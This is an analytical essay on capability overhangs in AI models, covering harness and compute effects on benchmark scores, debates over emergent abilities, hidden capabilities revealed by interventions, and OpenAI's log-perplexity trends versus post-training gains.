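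*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) reports that an automatic search for a better sentence raised the two arithmetic scores only slightly further, to 82.0% and 43.0%. Other methods still helped a lot. On GSM8K, Google's largest PaLM model scored 17.9% with ordinary solved examples and 56.9% when the examples included reasoning. It reached 74.4% when researchers also sampled several solutions and took the most common answer. All of these results date from 2022, so the gains came in a few large steps within a short time.

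### Converting gains into training compute

Thirty points on one test may be worth much more than thirty on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

CEG = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute developers would have needed to reach the improved score by training alone. For example, chain-of-thought prompting improved the GSM8K score of a PaLM model with 62 billion weights by more than moving to the 540-billion-weight version did. Google had trained both on the same amount of text, so training compute was proportional to the number of weights, and the gain was at least 540 / 62, or about 9. If a developer quadruples its training compute every year, a factor of 9 equals about 19 months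 of that growth, though only on this kind of problem.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. The techniques included prompts, tools, harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers, and light fine-tuning. They typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, but some were expensive to use. Generating 100 solutions and having a second model pick the best made each answer about 200 times as expensive.

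These factors probably overstate the general benefit. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their numbers from the papers that introduced each technique, whose choice of tests may have favored it. A factor can also be high because extra training barely helps on the task. The gains varied a lot by task. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools, beat a model with 20 times its training compute on factual and mathematical questions, but showed no significant gain in translation even though it had a translation tool. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting on more recent models.

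The factors for separate techniques also can't simply be multiplied together. AlphaCode's developers, who were building a programming system, added six techniques to a model one after another and raised its success rate from 6.7% to 12.2%. Together, the techniques gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 6. One technique supplied 3.8 of the 5.5 percentage points, and three of the others slightly lowered the score.

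METR (2024) measured the effect directly on GPT-4, using 195 tasks such as repairing a server or building a simple website. In a basic harness, the base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and used nearly 9,000 human ratings to train a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, an increase within the margin of error. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so 5% may be too low. Even so, OpenAI seems to have made most of the easy gains in GPT-4's performance before METR tried.

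Both studies are now history, because they predate the models trained to reason at length.

### Harnesses for current models

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares how well models program with the best harnesses from outside developers and with a minimal one. The advantage of a good harness peaked in late 2024, when it raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and had begun to shrink by late 2025. AISI could not tell whether harnesses had become less important or scores had come close to the maximum.

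*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives similar figures. GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% on programming tasks depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. On a newer set of programming tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes only 0.3% of the variation in results to the harness, 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task. The harness had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3, for example, used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

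A poor harness can still hide much of a model's ability. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 68% in one harness and 34% in another on the same benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% or 73.4% with the same model, depending on how completely its developers had connected it to the test. Choosing among good harnesses now makes little difference to programming scores, but an observer who relies on a bad one can underestimate a model by tens of percentage points.

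A recent case involves memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness. Buntz (2026) reported both scores on 3 September 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

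In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and it condenses long conversations before they exceed the model's memory. The extra points did not come from extra computation, since the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on games that the model solved in both harnesses.

The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, but the gap appears at every setting. The scores were 62.7% and 98.6% at the highest setting, and 35.2% and 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none". The 96.7% score is a little puzzling, because a model that does no private reasoning should have none to preserve. Better handling of the game's history may account for much of the gain.

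OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but it already used these settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming product, so that score is the better guide to what its customers had.

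Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different tests, and that TNW itself had compared them without saying so. With the Standard harness for both models, the improvement was 55 points instead of 92, so the change of harness accounts for less than half of the apparent jump.

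Google's AI co-mathematician combines a harness with much more computation. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coordinating agent divides a problem among other agents that search the literature, write programs, attempt proofs and review the results. The system solved 23 of 48 research-level problems (48%) in FrontierMath Tier 4, while its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19%. The developers did no special training. Epoch AI, the research organisation that ran the test, entered the problems itself, so the developers never saw them.

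Epoch AI's usual harness limits the number of tokens, whereas the co-mathematician's only limit was 48 hours per problem. It could also use Gemini Deep Think, a separate Google system, for proofs. The 29 extra points therefore come from tools, organisation and computing time together, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

### More computing time

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security firm Irregular, AISI varied computing time while keeping the type of harness the same. It let models spend up to 50 million tokens on each attempt at a hacking task. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Those released in November 2025 gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did. An average attempt at the full budget cost only about $10, so price alone doesn't explain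 why evaluators had missed these successes.

The success rate followed the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b · log₂(tokens)

Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, b. Raising the budget gradually therefore produces steady improvement with no sudden jump, although each further point requires a larger budget increase than the last.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. For the best current models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated that this length doubles every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. At that rate, the sevenfold difference (about 2.8 doublings) means the larger budget reveals abilities about 13 months before they would appear at the smaller one.

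Testing with the smaller budget also understates the speed of progress. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time shrinks accordingly, to about 2.9 months, the same gap equals eight months of progress. Both estimates of the gap are close to the guess of 6 to 12 months in the debate over Alfour's essay.

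That debate was also about whether the gap had grown since GPT-4. In hacking tasks, the part that depends on computing time has grown, because newer models make better use of a large computing budget. METR's GPT-4 agents, by contrast, had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. In programming, the part that depends on a well-designed harness seems to have shrunk. AISI keeps its small budget partly because, as it explains, models without the cap succeed so often on its narrow tasks that it can't calculate a time horizon.

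Larger budgets don't help on every task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 between ten and a thousand times the usual budgets. Scores rose substantially on mathematics, work in a computer terminal and expert-level questions. On medical conversations, every model's scores levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program. Long runs can also do harm. Zheng and colleagues saw agents get stuck in cycles of revision and rejection in which the reasoning became increasingly detached from the facts.

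### Whether a harness adds ability or reveals it

One can object that these gains are weak evidence of hidden ability in the model because the harness supplied that ability. *Position* (2026), a critique of programming benchmarks, argues that a score belongs to the whole system, in which the model is only one component. On this view, comparing the co-mathematician with Gemini 3.1 Pro means comparing two systems.

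The strength of this point depends on what the harness provides. Greenblatt and colleagues ruled out prompts that give a translating model a dictionary. By that standard, preserving a model's reasoning between moves reveals ability, since everything in the record came from the model. Literature search is closer to providing a dictionary. In one of Google's test problems, the co-mathematician looked up the exact wording of theorems, while the models without search relied on more general theorems that did not fit.

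When a model writes and runs programs, part of the result comes from the model and part from the tool. On a problem about tilings, the co-mathematician turned the main question into a logic puzzle and gave it to a standard solver. The model had to work out that this was possible, but the solver did a search that the model could hardly have done on its own.

Feedback can also supply part of the answer. In one version of the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, the models were told after each submission whether it was correct and could try again, up to 999 times. This is realistic for hacking, where an attacker usually knows when an attack has worked. A mathematician working on an open problem gets no such signal, so scores with feedback overstate what the models could do on such problems.

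The harness can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same help improves some models more than others. The newer models AISI tested gained more from large budgets than the older ones, and *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that the better harness can differ from model to model. For someone assessing a new model, whether a user could have built the same system on the day of release matters more than whether the model or the harness produced the gain. Most of these harnesses needed programming and computing time but no new training of the main model, so the abilities belong in the gap even where a tool did part of the work. But a score obtained with search or feedback is much weaker evidence of what the model had already learned.

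### How long the gains took to appear

| Model | What people added | Model available | Result reported | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | A request to reason in steps | About March 2022 | May 2022 | About 2 months |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | METR's prompts, tools and action picker | June 2023 | March 2024 | 9 months |
| Models in AISI's cyber tests | Budgets of up to 50 million tokens | November 2025 | March 2026 | 4 months |
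| Gemini 3.1 Pro | AI co-mathematician | Among Google's latest in May 2026 | May 2026 | Less than one model generation |
| GPT-6 Astra | Preserved reasoning and condensed history | September 2026 | September 2026 | None |

These delays are short, but the sample is biased towards short delays because researchers usually try new methods on new models. Few go back to test a 2026 method on a 2023 model, so an ability overlooked for three years would rarely appear in such a list. The original GPT-3 had been available for two years when Kojima and colleagues published their sentence, but gains from chain-of-thought prompting usually grow with model scale, so it is unclear how much of that time counts as delay.

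The gains were most sudden on narrow tests. Adding one sentence to the prompt more than quadrupled a score in arithmetic, and changing two settings nearly tripled a score in puzzle games. On METR's broader collection of tasks, months of work on prompts and tools added at most 8 points, and in AISI's tests each doubling of computing time added a little. Even gradual gains can look sudden if evaluators change their method all at once. If AISI raised its token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, the longest task on its chart would be seven times as long without any new model.

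## Whether jumps come from the measure or from learning

Test scores can jump even when no ability was hidden. The scoring method may make steady improvement look sudden, or a model may learn a skill abruptly during training. Both explanations come up in a long-running dispute over "emergent abilities".

### Abilities that seem to appear at a certain size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, for instance, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much training compute to do the same.

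Such thresholds can mislead experts. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, when its prompt contained one example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times the compute. The developers had underestimated what this kind of model could do with more compute, but there is no sign that GPT-3 itself had the ability.

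Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring explained part of the pattern. On six tasks, small models assigned higher probabilities to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance.

### Ten steps that must all be right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this suspicion into a general argument. If a task has L steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then

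P(whole task right) = p^L

For a task with ten steps, this gives:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 70% to 80% adds 8 points to the score for the whole task, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 55. Someone who sees only the final score will think the ability was nearly absent and then appeared suddenly.

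How sudden the rise looks over time depends on how quickly errors fall. Suppose the error rate per step halves every year. The ten-step score goes from 10% to 90% as the error rate falls from about 21% to 1%, which takes a little over four years. The score on a one-step task goes from 10% to 90% in just over three. So if errors fall at a steady rate, requiring ten correct steps makes the rise start later but doesn't make it faster. The main effect is a long period in which the model improves but its score barely moves, so observers underestimate the model.

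Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right, ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens they would have to change to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size.

Two other problems had made the jump look sharper. First, the tests were too short. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, and with more questions even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance. Second, there were few models to compare, and the largest had 26 times as many weights as the next largest.

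The pattern also appeared outside arithmetic. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave full credit if the model's most probable option was correct and none otherwise. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared. They also created a jump in image-recognition models by counting a success only when a model classified several images in a row correctly.

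This is strong evidence that scoring can produce apparent jumps, but the jumps can still matter. Someone who needs a working program gets little from one in which nine of ten necessary steps are right. An increase in the success rate from 35% to 90% is a large, real gain for that person, even if a forecaster who tracked accuracy on individual steps could have predicted it.

If a program can recognise a correct result, even a model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 70% of the time has a partly hidden ability. It completes the whole task in only about 3% of single attempts, but 100 independent attempts will include at least one success about 94% of the time.

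Some jumps remain when the scoring changes, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that every emergent ability is an illusion. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on MMLU and another set of exam questions, C-Eval, using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. By both measures, models started to improve only once their pretraining error had fallen below a certain level. So all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the jumps on these exams.

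### Skills that models learn suddenly

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for sudden learning within single training runs. They studied Pythia, a family of public language models with many saved versions from each run, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each size had ten runs with different random starting weights.

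In one task, the model saw a sequence of numbers, then most of the same sequence again, and had to supply the next number. The probability it gave the right answer stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. The timing varied from run to run. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. Every run at the two largest sizes learned it, but some smaller models never did.

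The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that control which earlier words it draws on. To test whether this change was the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the version from just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from just after it. This recovered most of the missing performance, which shows that the other parts were already in place before the jump. However, the earlier version didn't have a hidden ability in the usual sense, because the researchers had supplied a part it hadn't yet learned.

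Some of the preparation for a sudden gain can be gradual. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes small models learning tasks such as adding up the numbers in a moving window. Their error stayed level for a long time and then dropped, but their attention had been moving towards the right pattern before the drop. Someone who could look inside the models would have had a warning while the error was still level.

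Whether a model learns a skill also depends partly on luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training with 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, some models could add the longer numbers and the rest mostly couldn't. Once models were large enough to learn the skill at all, the share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

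Charts of model progress usually show one training run per size. If the chance that a run succeeds rises from 40% to 60% between two sizes, one pair of runs can easily show complete failure at the smaller size and complete success at the larger. Zhao and colleagues still found two groups in their experiment when they used a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring hadn't created the groups.

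They found a similar split in a Qwen model with half a billion weights. They made 80 copies, reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each to random values, and trained them on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, some copies still scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better. A Qwen model three times as large reached this point when questions made up 10% of the data.

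The copies near zero failed to give a valid multiple-choice answer, so much of this jump came from learning the format. An observer could mistake it for a jump in knowledge. The experiment only imitates separate training runs, because most of each copy's weights came from the same pretrained model. Training a leading model 80 times would cost far too much, so it is unclear how much luck matters at that scale.

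A broad measure may rise smoothly even if individual skills arrive suddenly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that the average error hides many small breakthroughs because they happen at different times. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, they grouped examples by when the model's error on them fell, which separated the digit positions. When they also split the error by the direction in which training had moved the weights, they could identify the skill of carrying a digit.

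Sudden learning is a good explanation for a jump on a narrow test but a weaker one for a jump on a broad index. Suppose an index averages 100 skills, and a model learns each one overnight, but on different nights. Each skill adds only one point, so the index rises steadily. The index could still jump if many skills depended on the same missing part, which can happen, at least in small models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes at the same point in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

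### An ability that appeared before ordinary prompts could show it

The experiment closest to the hidden-ability claim used models that make images. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied when a model learns to combine two features that appear only separately in its training data. They trained it on tiny pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, 2,048 of each, then asked for small blue circles, which it had not been trained on. They gave each request as numbers for colour and size, and used a separate program to judge the pictures.

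Early in training, the model answered these requests with pictures resembling one of the kinds it had seen, getting either the colour or the size wrong. Park and colleagues saved versions of the model along the way and tried three methods on each:

- They made the ordinary request for a small blue circle.
- They changed the model's internal activity by adding or subtracting the components that stood for particular concepts, such as "blue".
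- They asked for a stronger blue than usual, changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

They did this for five training runs. With the ordinary request, some runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and others never learned to. With either of the other methods, all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps.

The interventions alone can't explain the model's success, because they failed on versions from before about 6,000 steps. The model must have learned something by then that made them effective. Asking for a stronger blue also seems a reasonable prompt by the standard of Greenblatt and colleagues, since it doesn't tell the model how to combine colour with size.

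To find what earlier versions of the model lacked, Park and colleagues replaced the part that converts a request into the model's internal form with the same part from the end of a successful training run. Ordinary requests then worked from about the same point in training as the interventions had. So between 6,000 and 8,000 steps, the model was mainly learning to connect the request to an ability it already had.

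The delay was longer in a test with photographs of celebrities, where the model had to combine "female" and "with hat", a pairing missing from its training data. Ordinary requests never produced such pictures within 2 million training steps, but changing the model's internal activity produced them from about step 500,000.

This is good evidence that a model can have an ability that ordinary prompts don't show, but weaker evidence that hiding an ability creates a jump. In the circle experiment, the ability itself appeared suddenly, even with the best methods of drawing it out. With ordinary prompts, the jump appeared about 2,000 steps later in some runs and not at all in others.

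Park and colleagues suggest that generative models in general may learn hidden abilities this way, but they acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simple, artificial data. Their models had to combine two properties of one object, while writing a program or planning a research project involves many skills that depend on each other. The researchers also knew which combination to look for, whereas nobody has a complete list of combinations to try with a language model.

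### Seeing the jump coming in weaker models

Fine-tuning can reveal a jump early. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that weaker models could succeed at a task when fine-tuned on it than when given ordinary prompts. With more training examples, even weaker models succeeded.

They used this to predict when models would succeed without the extra training. They measured each model by its log-perplexity, L, its average error in predicting the next piece of text in pretraining. They described its score on a task as

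score = B + A · max(E − L, 0)

Here B is the score of a model that can't do the task, A is how quickly the score improves, and E is the level of error below which improvement begins. Fine-tuning on D examples moves that threshold according to

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The researchers estimated k, α and C from models fine-tuned on different amounts of data. They then reduced D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt to get a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

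To test the method, the researchers made predictions from saved versions of OpenLLaMA with 3 billion weights, which did about as badly as guessing when given ordinary prompts. They used versions with 7 and 13 billion weights to find the actual thresholds. The predictions were close on all four tasks. The researchers then checked how early they could have made them. The last column below assumes that a developer quadruples its training compute each year.

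| Task | Compute needed for success, relative to the models behind the prediction | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | 6 months |

These warning times are probably overestimates, because they count from the earliest successful prediction. On GSM8K, a later prediction narrowly missed before the method succeeded again. The test models also differed mainly in size and amount of training. A new training method or model design could move the threshold.

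Snell and colleagues also tried a harder programming test called APPS. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion weights, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that LLaMA 2 models would start to succeed at about 325 billion weights, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this on.

The jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA remained when Snell and colleagues scored the models' probabilities instead of their final choices. So a jump can remain under better scoring and still be predictable. But their fine-tuning method, like others, can't predict an ability nobody has thought to test.

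Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brought out abilities the weaker models already had or taught them something they would otherwise have learned later in pretraining. The answer matters little to a forecaster, but Christiano's argument depends on it.

### Telling the explanations apart

For any particular jump, a few checks give different results depending on the cause:

| Check | The score exaggerated steady progress | The model learned the skill suddenly | Someone found how to reveal an old ability |
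|---|---|---|---|
| Give partial credit for the same answers | The jump becomes a gradual rise | A jump usually remains | A jump usually remains |
| Use the new prompts, tools or light training on the older model | Little changes | Little changes | The older model improves about as much |
| Test saved versions from the new model's training with the same method | Partial scores rise gradually | The skill appears within a short period | The skill is present well before the ordinary prompt shows it |

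*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends similar checks and also suggests scoring easy and hard questions separately. A combined score can seem to have a threshold even when progress on each group is smoother. Testing more models between the old one and the new one also helps, because gradual progress can look like a jump when the models in between haven't been tested.

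The second check can give a false negative. Wei and colleagues report that prompting a model to reason in steps helped only models trained with more than about 10²³ operations. An older model just below such a threshold won't do better with the new prompt, although it may have most of the necessary skills. The check can also give a false positive if the "light" training is long enough to teach the ability.

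Outsiders can rescore a model's answers if the developer publishes them, and can retest older models that are still available. For most commercial models, only the developer can test versions saved during training or repeat part of the training run.

A jump can also have several causes at once. Suppose an old model scores 20% and a new one scores 80% with better tools. If the old model reaches 45% with the same tools, then 25 of the 60 points were available without a new model. The other 35 could come from sudden learning, from steady progress that the score had understated, or from a new training method that added ability.

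## The reasoning models of 2024 as a test

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Such models are the best natural experiment on hidden ability at full scale, because there are now separate measurements of OpenAI's base models and its finished products. If the products improved a great deal while the base models hardly changed, much of the new ability may already have been present in the base models.

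### Measuring the base model on its own

Log-perplexity, which Snell and colleagues used to predict when a skill would appear, measures how well a base model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in a text, take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, and average the results. For N tokens,

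L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own measurements in an essay called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of internal code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. The third column below converts each value into the typical probability of the correct token, e⁻ᴸ.

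| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| OpenAI's latest models as of November 2026 | Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model that began to solve open problems | About 0.76 | 47% | New results in mathematics |
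| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

These small differences add up over a long text. GPT-4 typically gives a 100-token passage about 3,000 times the probability that GPT-3.5 does (e⁸), and the model at 0.76 gives it more than three million times the probability that GPT-4 does (e¹⁵).

Pachocki thinks of AI development as two activities, pretraining a model whose abilities are hard to predict and then eliciting those abilities with prompts, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. He writes that GPT-4 could already make good use of a chain of thought, and that this led OpenAI to the "targeted elicitation of this capability and the creation of modern reasoning models". On this account, o1-preview revealed a capability that had been in GPT-4 since at least March 2023, 18 months earlier.

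Pachocki was there, so his account deserves some weight. But he gave it after the fact, and he wants the industry to adopt log-perplexity as a basis for safety limits. He also admits that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which log-perplexity value.

### Higher scores from a similar predictor

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's chart, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026. That is less than 0.09 in total, of which the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 accounted for 0.08.

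The finished models meanwhile improved a lot on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 153.8 for GPT-5.2. Epoch AI calculates the index by fitting one ability score to each model and a difficulty to each benchmark, so it can compare models that were never run on the same tests. Only differences and rates on this scale are informative. The 28-point gain equals two years of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year, or more than four and a half years at the rate of about 6 points a year before the reasoning models.

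Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.5 supports the same conclusion. GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in early 2025 without training it to reason at length, is close to GPT-5.5 on the chart. So a year before GPT-5.5, the public was already using a product whose base model could predict code about as well.

Taken at face value, these figures mean that most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from what it did after pretraining. They don't establish that GPT-5.2's capabilities were already hidden in GPT-4. Testing that would require giving GPT-4's base model the post-training that GPT-5.2 received and measuring how capable it became. OpenAI could run this experiment, but outsiders can't, because it has not published GPT-4's weights.

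GPT-4's reasoning was not fully hidden either. Kojima and colleagues had shown in 2022 that adding one sentence to a prompt could get an older model to work in steps, and by 2023 many users were asking GPT-4 to do the same. Most observers missed how much training could improve this step-by-step reasoning. METR's work on prompts and tools had added at most 8 points to GPT-4's score, so if the model had much more reasoning ability than it showed, training was needed to bring it out.

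### Whether the gain was a step or a steeper slope

If an overhang closes all at once, demonstrated ability jumps and then keeps rising at the old rate. A better method of adding ability can instead make it rise faster, with no large jump at first but a growing gap above the old trend. The table below compares the highest ECI score at each date with the old trend, drawn from June 2024, and the new trend, drawn from September 2024.

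| Date | Highest score | Old trend (6 points a year) | New trend (14 points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 130.0 | 130.0 | |
| September 2024 (o1-preview) | 135.9 | 131.5 | 135.9 |
| December 2024 (o1) | 142.3 | 133.0 | 139.4 |
| December 2025 (GPT-5.2) | 153.8 | 139.0 | 153.4 |

The best score rose 5.9 points between June and September 2024, which equals about a year of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the three months that passed leaves a noticeable jump of about nine months, or 4.4 points. But by December 2025 the best score was 14.8 points above the old trend, and about 10 of those points came from faster progress after the jump.

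The size of the step is uncertain because it depends on the scores of only a few models. If the steeper slope had already begun in June, it would account for 3.5 of the 5.9 points, and the step would shrink to 2.4. If o1's score in December is the better guide, the step was about 7 points, or nearly 15 months of progress at the old rate. The old rate is also uncertain. The best score rose by only 4.2 points in the 15 months from GPT-4's release to June 2024, and any step looks larger against that slower pace.

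Whatever the exact split, people who relied on the old trend did underestimate AI. A forecast that extended that trend from June 2024 would have been about 15 points too low by the end of 2025, which is roughly a year of progress at the new rate. Most of that error would have built up gradually, leaving plenty of time to notice it.

The simple version of the overhang argument predicts the step but not the steeper slope. A slowly closing gap could also explain the slope, if actual ability kept rising by 6 points a year while the gap shrank by 8 points a year. To account for the whole rise up to December 2025, the gap in 2024 would have had to be at least 14 points, or about two and a half years of progress at the old rate. The slope would also have to fall back once the gap closed, whereas a training method that keeps adding ability would not require that slowdown.

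The slope has not fallen back so far. In November 2026, nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024 on the forum LessWrong, that the slope had roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 and had been about constant before and after. If a closing gap were the whole explanation, the gap would by now need to have been more than 20 points. That seems unlikely, but the last part of the record can't settle the question because OpenAI's base models began to improve quickly again in 2026.

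Christiano's fuller argument does predict a steeper slope, because impressive results attract money and researchers. But investment takes time to produce better models, and the new slope began at about the same time as the step. nostalgebraist also found that the speed-up in 2024 happened only at OpenAI. OpenAI then held the lead for a while, so the trend of the best models nearly matched its own. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. A general surge in AI investment should have helped both companies at about the same time.

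nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning simply reached Anthropic later. Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to programming agents that help its staff build the next model. The data for a single company are sparse, so neither explanation is secure, but two similar breaks a year apart do look more like the spread of a method than like one overhang that the whole industry shared.

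### How far to trust the flat curve

The case for hidden ability depends on GPT-5.2's base model being little better than GPT-4's, but several features of the measurement could hide an improvement.

The most awkward complication is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI moved to about 200,000 for GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary generally cuts a text into fewer and longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4's logarithms add up to 910, for a log-perplexity of 0.91. If the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 tokens, a model that predicts the file exactly as well as GPT-4 will score 0.96. A model that scores 0.91 with the new tokenizer is therefore better than GPT-4 by 0.05, more than half the distance from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but the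 chart shows no improvement.

It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. Dividing the total by the number of bytes in the text instead of tokens would remove the problem. The problem matters less for the reasoning models than for the chart as a whole, because 23.8 of the 28 points gained on the ECI came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Among OpenAI's later models, log-perplexity appears to start falling again only with GPT-5.3.

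Comparisons between companies have the same difficulty. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's head of AI warns that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable. Microsoft could make one fair comparison because its MAI-2 model uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the same test code. MAI-2's base model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. A careful comparison of the two finished models would help show how much post-training can make models differ when their base models predict about equally well.

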